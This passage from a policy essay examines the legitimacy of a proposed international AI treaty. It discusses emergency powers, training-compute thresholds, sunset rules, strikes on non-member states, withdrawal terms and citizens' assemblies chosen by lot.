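Danger therefore lowers a requirement only if meeting it would make people less safe. A worldwide referendum before each stop order would take so long that the agency could reasonably skip it. A hearing two weeks after the order would reduce safety very little, as would a published explanation that left out dangerous technical details. In other respects danger raises the standard, because an agency strong enough to prevent a catastrophe could also do great harm. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the risk is greater on the present course.

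### Who judges that the danger exists

The MIRI draft mostly replaces judgement with a numerical limit. AI development that exceeds the limit without the agency's permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The advantage is that developers know the limit in advance and inspectors can check compliance. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so they suggest a cautious limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as many training operations as they would allow. Like the European threshold, this limit is partly a choice about risk, and the people who live under it have a claim to share in that choice.

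*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty instead. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains that members would pause AI if AI safety institutes determined that its risks had become unacceptable. That judgment again goes beyond what tests can show, and most of the institutes belong to governments. In 2025 the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government that wanted its companies to win could appoint officials who would find the risk acceptable.

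The Roman republic dealt with a similar problem by dividing the roles. The Senate decided when there was an emergency and asked a consul to name a dictator, who normally served for no more than six months. This worked for about three centuries, but Sulla and Caesar later held the office without the usual time limit, and the republic did not last long after them. An AI treaty could have scientists report what models can do, a council decide whether this amounts to an emergency, and a Director-General give the orders. The MIRI draft instead has the Director-General both identify the emergency and respond to it for the first thirty days.

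### How an emergency ends

Emergency powers often outlast the events that led to them. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than 45 years. The MIRI treaty would have no end date. The thirty-day limit on the Director-General's emergency changes is a real safeguard, but after that a single vote of the council could keep a change in force indefinitely.

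Scher and colleagues quote a 2025 public statement that would lift a ban on superintelligence only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The tens of thousands of people who signed it were right to ask for both, since scientists can't accept a risk on everyone's behalf. But nobody has the job of finding out whether the world's public has agreed.

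In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers should need a larger majority each time they are extended. A legislature could first extend them by a simple majority, but later extensions, two months apart, would need 60, then 70, then 80 per cent. In a council of fifteen governments, this would mean eight votes, then nine, eleven and twelve. Four governments with doubts could eventually block an extension, so supporters would have to keep producing evidence that the powers were needed.

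Ackerman was thinking of terrorist attacks, after which the immediate danger usually fades. The danger from AI may grow instead, and four governments could then lift a necessary ban because they were tired of it or hoped to profit. His rule better suits an order against one company, since a few months should be enough to examine its model. The review conferences held every three years under the MIRI draft could vote on whether to continue a general limit on training.

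### States that never agreed

The MIRI draft would let a member state sabotage or bomb computers in a country that had not accepted the treaty, if the member had credible evidence that someone there was about to develop superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. The attacking state would assess the evidence itself. The council would review the attack afterwards, but nothing in the draft prevents the attacker from voting on its own case.

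The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article refers to armed attacks, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits a state to strike first. Even a justified strike would not give the attacker authority over the country it attacked. Similarly, we may stop a neighbour from storing explosives beside our bedroom wall, but this doesn't entitle us to make the rules for their house.

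Under Christiano's principle, other states would not have to respect an unreasonable refusal to join. But a government might refuse because it hoped AI would lead to better medicine, or because the United States and China had written the rules without it, and neither is obviously a bad reason. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Barbados summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that it needed to spread more quickly in the global South.

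Governments could treat outsiders more mildly. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. Mottley wanted each government to have a "kill switch" that cuts off access to a company's models in an emergency. Each government would apply these measures to its own market, without needing a world authority. But they would not protect Barbados from a model that caused damage from a laboratory abroad.

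States would also find it hard to leave the MIRI treaty. They would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hand over or disable their large groups of chips before leaving. They could still come under attack afterwards. A government would therefore have only one real opportunity to consent, when it joined, even though the agency could later tighten the limits on training repeatedly.

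### Assemblies chosen by lot

Citizens' assemblies could give people a say that does not depend on their governments. Organisers choose people by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them time and expert evidence, and ask for their recommendations.

The Global Assembly, a worldwide assembly on climate change, met in 2021. Its organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, recruited people near each one, and then drew 100 members from 49 countries. About 70 of them lived on ten dollars a day or less. The members met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks, and local hosts helped with translation and internet connections. They presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, asking for, among other things, laws against "ecocide", the severe destruction of nature.

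The assembly showed that a lottery can reach people who almost never appear at diplomatic conferences, and that they can agree on a text. It had little visible effect on the negotiations, because no government had promised to answer it. A hundred people are also too few to include every minority. A group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity, about 82 million people, would have no member in 37 per cent of such assemblies. Barbados would, on average, have a member in about one in 290, so Mottley would have reason to prefer one state, one vote.

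The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection to giving such assemblies the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that the members resemble the public at first but stop doing so as they spend weeks learning and changing their minds. The rest of the public may still hold the opinions that the members have given up. If the assembly's decision is binding, everyone else has to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove.

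Defenders of assemblies reply that we already let juries, which are also chosen by lot, send people to prison. The political theorist Hélène Landemore adds that a lottery treats people as equals because everyone has the same chance to serve. Someone who accepts Raz's service conception might say that we should defer to the assembly if it decides better than we would. But a jury applies laws that voters can change, whereas an AI assembly would make the rule itself. And an equal chance to serve gives each person very little control when that chance is one in 82 million. Lafont's objection therefore seems right for an assembly that could order or lift a ban on its own.

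Lafont still thinks assemblies are useful for starting public debate. If ordinary people change their minds about a policy after studying it, everyone else has a reason to ask why. An AI agency's rules could require it to consult an assembly on how much risk is acceptable before each vote to renew a general limit, and to reply publicly if it disagreed. The assembly could also put subjects on the council's agenda, which would give people in dictatorships a little of the power that Bohman thought everyone should have. But this would work only if their governments let the organisers recruit freely and left the members alone afterwards. It would be hard to get China to promise this, and its people would fill about one seat in six.
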